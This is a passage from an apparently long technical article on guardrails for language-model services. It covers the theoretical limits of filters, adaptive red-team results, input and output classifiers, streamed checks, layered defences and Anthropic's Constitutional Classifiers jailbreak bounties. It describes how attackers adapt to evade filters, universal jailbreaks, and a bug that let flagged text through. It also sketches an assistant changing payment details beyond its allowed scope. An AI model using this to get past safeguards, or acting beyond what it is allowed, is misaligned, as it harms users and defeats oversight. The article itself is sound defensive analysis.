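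4. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, it is therefore true that "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*".
5. Now write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker confirms that statement. Only the number *n* itself changes from one version of this program to the next, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n*.
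6. If the program ever output a prompt *x*, a program shorter than *n* would have output *x*, and the confirmed statement would be false. So the checker never confirms any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

The prompt in step 3 resembles a mixed message. The step relies on the exclusion test because the whole prompt remains forbidden despite the harmless sentence.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". But the six steps establish only that a checker cannot prove certain facts about how long a program must be to output a given prompt, and a filter doesn't need those facts to block the prompt. A filter that blocked everything would stop every forbidden prompt, and the search in step 5 already assumes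 that a program can go through the forbidden prompts one by one. To reach his conclusion, the proof would need another premise connecting what a checker cannot prove with what a filter fails to block, and Vassilev does not supply one.

Amer and colleagues reach a similar limit with clearer conditions. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. When any text can occur, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine in finite time whether the policy forbids any given text. This follows because an exact guard and such an algorithm do the same thing, which is to classify every text correctly. Their theorem concerns model outputs, but the argument applies equally to an input classifier, since users can type anything.

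An algorithm can check any text for phrases on a banned list, but no algorithm can exactly enforce a ban on every program that would delete a file if run. Such an algorithm could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible. For an undecidable policy like this one, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that misses nothing forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run, and shows that no finite blocklist can cover an infinite set of dangerous programs.

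"About banking" must be defined exactly before it can be decidable or undecidable, so these theorems don't rule out a perfect topic filter for the bank. The bank's filter will still make mistakes for the more ordinary reasons already described.

The theorems also don't determine how often a guard fails. Amer and colleagues show this with an imaginary guard that uses a finite list of texts covering 99.9% of what actually occurs. It passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, including the undecidable ones, although there may be no general method for building it.

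Real services also limit the length of a message, so the number of possible messages is finite. An exact guard then exists in principle, since it could be a complete list of messages and their verdicts. Vassilev extends his theorem to limited lengths too, but his practical point there is that nobody could test every message. He is right, since 26 letters and a space already form more than 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters.

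### Raising the cost of each success

Even if every filter has some prompt that defeats it, that prompt may be very hard to find, and Vassilev stresses that his proof does not show attackers how to find it. He argues that defenders should make the search take too much effort. In NIST's announcement, he recommends that organisations use red teams (testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf), keep updating the guardrails with what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

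As a rough estimate, if attempts are independent and each costs one cent, a success costs 50 cents on average when 2% of attempts pass the filter, and $50 when one in 5,000 passes. Fifty cents is more than most people would pay for a poem about autumn, so a mediocre topic filter may be enough to stop people from using the bank's model as a free writing tool. But it won't deter someone who expects to gain thousands of dollars from a success.

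People also need fewer attempts on average when they share a wording that works, because only the first of them has to search for it. Vassilev notes that attackers who exploit a weakness in one company's system soon exploit it elsewhere. How quickly an operator updates the filter may therefore matter as much as how many attempts the first success took. Vassilev doesn't estimate what it would cost to make attacks too expensive, and an operator can only find out by testing.

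### How to run a fair test

A fixed collection of test messages can't measure how hard a filter is to evade, because nobody revises the messages after a block. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two of them, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones.

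These results don't predict how a filter will do in ordinary use. The researchers gave the attackers a lot of computing power, chose the type of attack they expected to work best against each defence, and tested every defence on its own. The 12 defences also include methods other than input filters. Still, the results are a strong reason to distrust a low attack success rate from a fixed test. This applies to the 7.8% of PAGE's mixed messages that Uber's filter passed, because nobody adapted those messages to the filter.

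In a fair test, therefore, testers should know how the filter works and be able to change their messages after each block. The test should also set a limit on attempts in advance and report the share of requests that got through after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

To compare two filters, a tester should set them to block the same share of legitimate messages. Suppose one filter catches 90% of disallowed messages and blocks 4% of legitimate ones, while another catches 80% and blocks 1%. The first may be the better filter, or it may just have a lower threshold. Lowering the second filter's threshold until it also blocks 4% of legitimate messages would show which filter catches more disallowed messages at that rate.

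Mishra and colleagues used this method to compare probes with the guarded models' own refusals. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The probe readings taken just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32%. Part of that gain came from labeling errors, because the researchers' automatic labels counted some replies as answers when the model had hedged or refused in unusual words.

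The tester should compare the filters at a false-block rate that is acceptable for the service. If a filter must block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate messages, its detection rate at a 5% false-block rate is nearly irrelevant. Measuring such low rates takes many messages. If a filter blocks none of 3,000 independent legitimate messages, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true false-block rate is below 0.1%.

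Test messages should also differ from the training data in more than their exact words. In Akinrele and Gowda's tests of detectors for instructions that try to override a system, large neural classifiers did best overall, but no detector did best on every test set. A simple classifier based on words did surprisingly well on one of the harder sets. Even a change in who writes the test messages can affect the results, as it did for the GovTech filter.

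The legitimate messages matter just as much. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier work in which detectors blocked harmless prompts because they contained words such as "ignore" or "system". A bank's topic filter might similarly block messages that ask two banking questions, or that mention a daughter's music course or a trip before asking about a fee. Ideally, the test would use such messages from real customers. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of them and measure the false-block rate on another, because a threshold will look better than it is when tested on the messages used to choose it.

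No guard can enforce an undecidable policy without errors, so Amer and colleagues recommend that a requirement state the tolerated error rate, the intended use and the adversary. The bank might require that its filter block at most 0.5% of last month's banking questions, and that testers who know its design get no more than 5% of their mixed messages through within 100 attempts each. This requirement is specific enough that a supplier can fail it, unlike a promise that the filter is 99% accurate.

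## What checking the answer adds

An input classifier has to predict what the guarded model will do with a message. An output check reads the model's answer, so it can let a refusal through and block an answer that complies with a disallowed request.

Suppose the message about the fee and the poem gets past the bank's topic filter. The guarded model might respond in four ways:

| The guarded model's answer | What the output check should do |
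|---|---|
| Gives the fee and declines the poem | Pass it |
| Gives the fee and writes the poem | Stop the poem |
| Declines both | Pass it, though the customer still lacks the fee |
| Writes only the poem | Block it |

The input classifier receives the same 16 words in all four cases, so it must produce the same result. Blocking the message prevents the poem in the second and fourth cases, but in the first it keeps the customer from getting a good answer.

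The output check has to distinguish a poem from a sentence about poems. It should allow an answer such as "A transfer to Canada costs $15, but I can't write poems." Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trains a classifier to label separately whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused or complied, and whether the answer is harmful. This keeps a safe refusal from counting as a violation. But neither "refused" nor "complied" fully describes an answer that gives the fee and declines the poem.

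In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) add a third category for answers that partly refuse and partly comply. They judge safety only by what the answer contains, so an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions counts as unsafe. Their output check uses the same rulebook as their input classifier, *HaloGuard 1.0*, so an operator can compare the two verdicts on one exchange.

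*Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber uses the same language model to check both users' questions and its assistants' answers for topic. Each assistant has one scope, written as separate lists of what users may ask and what the assistant may answer. Uber's test collection includes poems as examples of answers the assistants shouldn't give.

### Harmful prompts and harmful answers

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often a harmful prompt leads to a harmful answer. (They are a different team from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, who tested readings of a model's activations.) They gave 6,000 prompts from four public collections to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each answer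 complied with a malicious intent. After dropping 56 pairs that received no clear judgement, the researchers had 41,944 pairs of prompt and answer.

Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. The judge agreed with one on 95.4% of them and with the other on 92.6%, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.6%. So the judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. But one person labelled 161 answers harmful and the other 103, which shows how much the total depends on what the labeller considers harmful.

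Although 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", only 1,535 of the 41,944 answers (3.66%) were harmful. The prompt label and the answer label agreed on 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the labels agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.06.

The low agreement between prompt and answer labels follows almost entirely from the totals, so it doesn't show that the prompt labels are nearly worthless. If 53% of prompts are labelled malicious and 3.66% of answers are harmful, the two labels can't agree on more than about 51% of pairs. The reported agreement implies that only about 50 of the 1,535 harmful answers followed a prompt labelled benign. A filter that blocked every prompt labelled malicious would therefore have prevented about 97% of the harmful answers. It would also have blocked more than half of the prompts, and at least 93% of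 the answers it prevented would have been safe.

The two labels also measure slightly different things. Of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious, 520 come from a collection where the label means a harmful instruction. The other 2,658 (84%) come from two collections where it means a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A model can obey an injection and still write something harmless, which the judge would call safe. Mishra and colleagues point out that the labels differ in meaning, but they don't report agreement for each collection, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from models refusing harmful requests and how much from the different definitions.

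The differences between models are better evidence, because they don't depend on the prompt labels. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Of those 509, 159 drew one from exactly one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven.

A filter that blocked exactly the 509 prompts would prevent every harmful answer, but it would block about 3,560 pairs to stop 1,535 harmful ones, a precision of about 43%. No filter that uses only the prompt could prevent all the harmful answers in this collection with higher precision, because the prompt doesn't indicate which of the seven models will answer.

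But a bank usually runs one model and could train its input classifier on that model's failures. Such a classifier might predict them fairly well until the bank changed the model. In this study, some of the advantage of checking the answer therefore comes from combining seven models.

### How much the answer helps a classifier

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether classifiers could identify the harmful pairs. They fine-tuned five existing classifiers on pairs of prompt and answer, then tested each one on the prompt alone and on the prompt with its full answer.

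The reported metric is the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, while one that scores pairs at random has an area about equal to the share of harmful pairs, which is 0.036 in the test set.

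| Classifier | Area, prompt only | Area, with answer | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (injection detector) | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (injection detector) | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
| WildGuard (harm classifier) | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| LAYA (small decision model) | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| Llama Guard 3 (harm classifier) | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |

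The test set has 6,998 pairs, of which about 249 are harmful. When given the answers, Llama Guard caught about 218 of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged about 73 harmless ones. LAYA, the best classifier on prompts alone, caught about 153 and wrongly flagged about 167.

The jump from 0.052 to 0.885 overstates how much the answer adds. Llama Guard's score on prompts alone is close to random, but the other classifiers got areas of 0.38 to 0.51 from the same prompts, so the prompts contain useful information that Llama Guard didn't use. The researchers had trained it with the answers present, so it may have learned to rely on them.

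The same objection applies less strongly to the other four, whose areas rose by 0.19 to 0.31. They too had learned from complete pairs, so a classifier trained only on prompts might have narrowed the gap. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't train one. Prompt-only performance would have to improve a lot to reach 0.885, so the answer probably helps, but the study doesn't show by how much.

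Fine-tuning also mattered. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard's area under the curve was only 0.252 even with the answers included, and no classifier's precision exceeded about 0.50. An operator that uses a purchased output check without testing it against its own policy may get little of the benefit.

An output check can make more errors than an input filter even though it has more information, because judging an answer can be harder than judging a request. Across six English test collections, the output check in *HaloGuard 2.0* missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. The same developers' input classifier, which is the same size, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, which labels both prompts and answers, the input classifier had an F1 of 95.9 on prompts and the output check had 71.9 on answers. These figures describe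 two different tasks, so they don't show that the input classifier would prevent more harmful answers.

An output check can also block answers that its developer meant to allow. In OpenAI's pet example, the last test question requests advice for a new dog owner, and the developer expected it to pass both checks. The output check gave the answer a 3 out of 5 for recommending breeds, which was just enough to block it.

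### How much of the answer a classifier needs

If a check works on the opening of an answer, the service can stop a bad answer early. Mishra and colleagues tested this by giving their fine-tuned classifiers the first 10% of each answer, then 20%, and so on. With 30%, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the area under the curve they had with the full answer. Four of the five made most of their gain within the first 10%.

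For those four, the prompt alone already gave 55% to 72% of the full area, so the opening of the answer added only part of the 85% to 95%. The answer's effect is clearer for Llama Guard, whose area rose from about 0.05 with no answer to 0.78 with 30% of it.

This makes sense when a message contains one request. The guarded model usually starts by refusing or complying and continues the same way. But the answer to the bank customer may spend its first third on the fee and only then start the poem. Mishra and colleagues didn't test mixed messages separately, so their 30% result is weak evidence about such messages.

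A working monitor would also face problems that the experiment avoids. An answer's length is unknown until it ends, so the monitor couldn't be set to check at the 30% point. It would have to check the same answer many times, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The researchers scored each length separately and didn't run a monitor that stops answers, so they can't say how many safe answers one would cut off.

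Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on finished answers, then had it judge each answer again after every new token. It still caught 98% of harmful answers, but it stopped 37% of the harmless ones, compared with the 7% it flagged when it judged only finished answers.

To address this, they built a collection of about 29,000 pairs with a label for each word and trained a classifier on partial answers to score each token as it arrives. At the same size, this classifier caught 97% of harmful answers and stopped only about 2% of harmless ones. On average, it detected harm after the first 18% of an answer.

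### Checking a finished answer or a stream

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. An operator that adds an output check has to decide whether to keep displaying answers this way. Suppose the bank's model writes 40 tokens per second and produces a 400-token answer, in which the poem starts after 60 tokens. Suppose also that a check that reads the answer as the model writes it needs 10 tokens of the poem to recognise it.

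| Design | Wait for the first words | Tokens the model writes | Tokens of the poem the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the finished answer, then show it | 10 seconds | 400 | 0 |
| Show the answer at once, check it at the end | None | 400 | 340, until the service removes them |
| Check the answer as it streams | None | 70 | 10 |
| Same, but hold back the latest 20 tokens | Half a second | 70 | 0 |

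Checking the finished answer is the simplest design and the safest for text, but customers wait ten seconds for a reply that could have started at once. Nearly all of that delay comes from waiting for the model to finish. In load tests of Uber's filter, the median call for the check itself took between 19 and 25 milliseconds.

Wasted computation is a smaller concern when bad answers are rare. If 3.66% of answers are harmful and they are as long as the rest, discarding them all wastes 3.66% of what the model writes. The share could be higher, because harmful answers tend to be long. In Li and colleagues' collection, they average about 416 words, compared with 163 for safe answers to harmful prompts. Waste matters more to a bank that mainly worries about people using its model as a free writing tool, because generating a poem costs the bank money even if the user never sees it.

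The service can't take back text that the customer has already read. An unwanted poem does no harm in the second before it disappears, but a private address or a dangerous instruction might. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can't accept any exposure on the most severe subjects to hold back a short buffer of text, as in the last row of the table. The buffer has to hold more tokens than the check usually needs to recognise disallowed text.

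In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) try to stop an answer before harmful text appears. For each partial answer in their training data, they had four language models write several continuations and a judge score each one for harm. They then trained their own check to predict the average score from the partial answer. On 813 unsafe answers, the largest version of the check stopped 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and another 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. A comparable check that looks for harm already in the text missed 7.9%.

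Even a check that counts as "on time" here can let the user read a whole unsafe sentence. With a mixed message, the check might also stop the answer too early. Because it reads the customer's message, it could predict the poem while the model is still explaining the fee, and cut off the explanation, which the customer is entitled to.

Speed limits what a streamed check can do. The check in *HaloGuard 2.0* takes about 22 milliseconds per step on one high-end processor, which is fast enough for a model that writes up to about 45 tokens per second. It would fall behind a faster model unless it processed several tokens at a time. Lenin and colleagues highlight a figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token, but this is the time for one step divided among 64 conversations. The next verdict in each conversation still takes almost 24 milliseconds.

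For similar reasons, it is rarely practical for an output check to write out its reasoning before each verdict. Na compared two versions of one 1.24-billion-parameter model, trained on the same examples with and without written reasoning. Their average F1 scores were almost identical, 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A smaller classifier that writes no text scored 82.90 using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. Reasoning might still help with harder cases, and Na suggests that current tests may be too easy to show the benefit. The small classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so it could miss a poem at the end of a long answer.

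### Mixed answers

When the guarded model answers both requests in a mixed message, its answer is mixed too, and an output check that gives the whole answer one score can make the same pooling mistake as an input classifier. Even plainly harmful answers contain a lot of harmless text. In the harmful answers to harmful prompts that Li and colleagues collected, 46% of the sentences were harmful. If a check scored those sentences 0.95 and the rest 0.05, then averaged the scores, a typical harmful answer would score about 0.46, and a check with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through.

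The allowed and disallowed parts can take up different shares of the answer than of the question. The customer's requests for the fee and the poem are about equally long, but the bank's chatbot can give the fee in one sentence, while a poem may run to 20 lines. An output check that averages over the whole answer would probably catch that. It could still miss a single sentence of medical advice added to three paragraphs about fees.

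A streamed check that stops the answer at the first alarm in effect uses the maximum score over all positions. This avoids averaging but causes more false alarms on long answers. Li and colleagues let the operator set how many tokens the check must mark as harmful before it stops the answer. Increasing that number from one to ten raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Unlike with a mean, harmless text can't cancel out tokens the check has already counted. But a very short disallowed passage may never reach the required number.

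Training data can also lead a check to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. In the first collection that Lenin and colleagues used for training, 97.8% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, and a check can do well on such examples using the prompt alone. To find out whether their check was ignoring the answer, they made 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

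The check flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe one alone. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. The check largely duplicated the input classifier, but it was slower and cost more to run.

The developers then trained a copy of the check on about 106,000 new answers. They paired each harmful answer with a safe one to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones began with safe text. The released version averages the weights of the original and the retrained copy, and its average F1 is 83.6, up from 72.8. Averaging the weights loses some ability to detect late harm. In an earlier round, the retrained copy detected 72.6% of harm that began partway through an answer, while the averaged version detected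 47.6%. However, the retrained copy had a lower overall F1, at 76.3 compared with 81.0.

An operator that expects mixed messages might therefore prefer the version with the worse overall score. Standard tests won't reveal this, because they contain few answers that start well and turn bad. In the test that Kavumba and colleagues used for timing, the answer was unsafe from its first sentence in 91% of cases. Almost all of this research concerns harm, so a bank would have to run its own test on answers that state a fee and then add a poem.

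If the check does work on such answers, it allows a better response than an input classifier can. When the fee comes first, the service can stop the answer where the poem begins, and the customer still learns the fee. If the model starts with the poem, stopping there loses the fee too, and the service would have to ask the model for a new answer without the poem.

### When the answer alone is not enough

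"It costs about $40" is a banking answer if the customer asked about a transfer, but not if she asked about a concert ticket. The output check in OpenAI's example takes only the answer as input, so it couldn't distinguish the two cases. A joint check, such as the one in *HaloGuard 2.0*, could, because it judges the answer together with the question. But that check's failure on the 332 pairs shows the risk of including the question. A developer should test a joint check on good and bad answers to the same question, since otherwise a high score may come from the question alone.

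Checking the final answer can't prevent actions the guarded model takes before writing it. Suppose a bank's assistant has tools to look up balances and change payment details, but the bank lets customers use it only for balances. A customer asks for her balance and, in the same message, asks to have her rent sent to a different account. If the topic filter passes the message and the model carries out both requests, the payment details change before the output check runs. Blocking the answer then makes matters worse, because the customer won't learn that her rent is going to a different account.

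Neither *HaloGuard 2.0* nor *Persona Guardrail* checks such actions. Uber's output check may catch an answer that reveals a forbidden action, but it doesn't inspect the steps in between, and Uber's engineers list checking each tool call before it runs as future work. OpenAI's example saves time by running the topic filter and the guarded model simultaneously, but this is riskier when the model can take actions. A model with access to payments could move money before the filter finishes.

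## How layers combine, and what they leave open

A layered defence puts several safeguards in series, so a disallowed request has to get past all of them. A bank might run a topic filter on each message, instruct the guarded model to keep to banking, and check the answer before the customer sees it. An extra layer helps less if it misses the same messages as the others.

### The arithmetic of two layers

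Suppose a topic filter and an output check each miss 10% of disallowed requests. If their errors are independent, the output check misses a tenth of what the filter passes, and 1% of disallowed requests get through both. If their errors are correlated, the share that gets through is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The output check then misses 55% of what the filter lets through, although it misses only 10% of disallowed requests overall.

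A third layer can help even less. If all the layers succeed or fail together on half of the requests and err independently on the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A third layer with a 10% miss rate then lowers the combined miss rate from 5.5% to 5.05%, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 5%. If the errors were independent, three layers would miss 0.1%.

False blocks add up across layers. Two layers that each block 1% of legitimate messages together block about 2% if their errors are independent, and four such layers block 3.9%. The total is lower when layers tend to make the same mistakes, because the messages they wrongly block overlap.

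An operator can also block a message only when both layers flag it. The table compares the two rules for layers that each miss 10% of disallowed requests and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones.

| Rule | Disallowed missed, independent errors | Disallowed missed, correlation 0.5 | Legitimate blocked, independent errors | Legitimate blocked, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either layer flags | 1% | 5.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
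| Block only if both flag | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If a request is blocked only when both layers flag it, adding a second layer blocks fewer legitimate requests but lets more disallowed ones through. That tradeoff makes sense when the first layer takes little compute and flags too many legitimate requests.

To measure the correlation between the two layers' errors, an operator has to run both layers on the same disallowed requests, including those the first layer blocks. If each layer misses 100 of 1,000 requests, about 10 of those misses would be shared if the errors were independent, and 55 shared misses would mean a correlation of 0.5. An operator can't get this count from the logs of a service that checks answers only after the filter has passed the question, because those logs contain no answers to the blocked questions.

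### Why layers miss the same messages

Layers often share training data. If a developer's synthetic examples never include a certain kind of request, every classifier trained on them has the same gap. Layers built on the same base model may also misclassify the same wording. Uber uses one language model to check both questions and answers, so if it misclassifies a question as banking, it may misclassify the answer the same way.

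Two filters can also miss the same messages because they share a rule. Suppose both apply the presence test, so they pass every mixed message, and each misses 5% of the other disallowed messages, independently of the other filter. In a test without mixed messages, only about 0.25% of disallowed messages would get through both. But if one in ten disallowed messages is mixed, each filter misses 14.5% of them all, and 10.2% get through both. The correlation between the filters' errors is then about 0.66, all of it due to the mixed messages.

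A more accurate second filter would hardly change the 10.2% if it also applied the presence test. Switching either filter to the exclusion test would remove most of it.

### Anthropic's system of January 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered defence that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers have since moved to another design, but the paper is still useful because it reports how much protection the layers added and what drawbacks they had.

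The developers start from a constitution that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. For example, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers then translate and reword these examples to make more, add attacks that a model invented, and mix in ordinary harmless text to limit false blocks. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

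Sharma and colleagues used the same data to train an input classifier and an output classifier that can stop a streamed answer at any token. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. In the system they tested on people, however, both classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model being guarded. Because all three layers came from the same model, some of their holes were more likely to line up.

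The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to answer the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten set questions. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards.

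The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports combined.

One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but only because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this, so an operator should test the whole system as customers will use it.

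The emphasis on universal jailbreaks assumes that someone without expertise would need help at many steps of a complicated process. If they needed ten answers, and each had an independent 60% chance of getting through, all ten would get through only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak makes the successes highly correlated, which removes this protection. The bank's topic filter never had this protection, because a customer who wants a poem needs only one answer to get through.

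The system that withstood the 3,000 hours was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a new version with smaller classifiers and rules that covered only chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

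The paper's abstract gives both the 3,000 hours of human testing and the 0.38% refusal figure, but they describe different systems. The 0.38% is for an improved version that the human testers never attacked. With rules as broad as those of the tested system, the improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how the attack success rate fell as they added layers, using a sample of the testers' prompts:

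| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that refusal training had missed, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. These figures aren't enough to determine how correlated the two classifiers' errors were. That would also require the attack success rate with the output classifier but no input classifier.

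Refusal training probably looks weaker here than it is. The testers had changed their questions to get past the classifiers, and a model is less likely to refuse a question that no longer looks harmful. The testers also lost some detail by making these changes, which is probably why only 16% succeeded even without safeguards.

Both classifiers screen for harmful content, so they would let the bank customer's fee question and poem through. If a message paired a harmless question with a harmful one, the input classifier should block the whole message. If it missed the harmful question, the output classifier should stop the answer when the harmful part begins.

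### Checking the question and the answer together

Checking the question and the answer separately leaves a gap, because a person can arrange an exchange in which each looks harmless on its own. To address this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced both of Anthropic's classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together.

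The joint check first reads the user's message alone and can block it, as an input classifier would. If the message passes, the guarded model starts its answer, and the check reads each new batch of tokens together with the message and the answer so far. The software stores its results for the earlier text, so each batch adds little computation.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier also worked as a joint check without special training. By contrast, the joint check in *HaloGuard 2.0* at first usually gave the same verdict to a good and a bad answer to the same question. The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues measured how many attacks got through. A check could do well on that measure by blocking suspicious questions, even if it was poor at telling answers apart.

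A new test used eight forbidden questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system with separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to the joint check. The rate per query fell by about half. With so few vulnerabilities, though, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four if the two systems were equally robust.

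The joint check also took longer to defeat. Four attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack on the joint check worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The joint check cost 50% more than the two classifiers it replaced, since a larger model now had to read every answer.

### Sending suspicious exchanges to a stronger check

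To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller joint check in front of the larger one. The smaller check reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger check, which decides whether to block them. The smaller check uses about a third as much compute per exchange, so the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger check on everything. The smaller check accounts for 77% of that average.

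A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second reading, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

The version they call production-grade starts with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, so the first stage costs almost nothing. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score with that of an external classifier:

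final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In the table, the cost is that of the safeguards alone, relative to the separate input and output classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One joint check | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
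| Small joint check, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production-grade system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single joint check. This is the firmest result because the comparison doesn't depend on a handful of rare events.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The three newer systems had one, two and five vulnerabilities, and these counts are too small to show much about which is best. Together, the systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. If nothing had improved, a drop that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. But the conditions also changed between tests, including the guarded model and how Anthropic paid testers.

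Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade one. Experts outside that programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the new design explains a fall of about a third, and other changes explain the rest of the gap. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. It includes any justified refusals, so the false-block rate can't be higher than 0.05%.

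The researchers also measured whether different layers make different mistakes. On a collection of attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so reading the guarded model's activations seems to add information that running a second classifier on the text doesn't.

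That result seems to conflict with the finding by Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar that probes mostly do no better than simple text classifiers or the model's own refusals. But the studies used different models, training data and attacks, and adding a probe to a classifier can help even if the probe is no better on its own. An operator would have to measure the benefit on its own system. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

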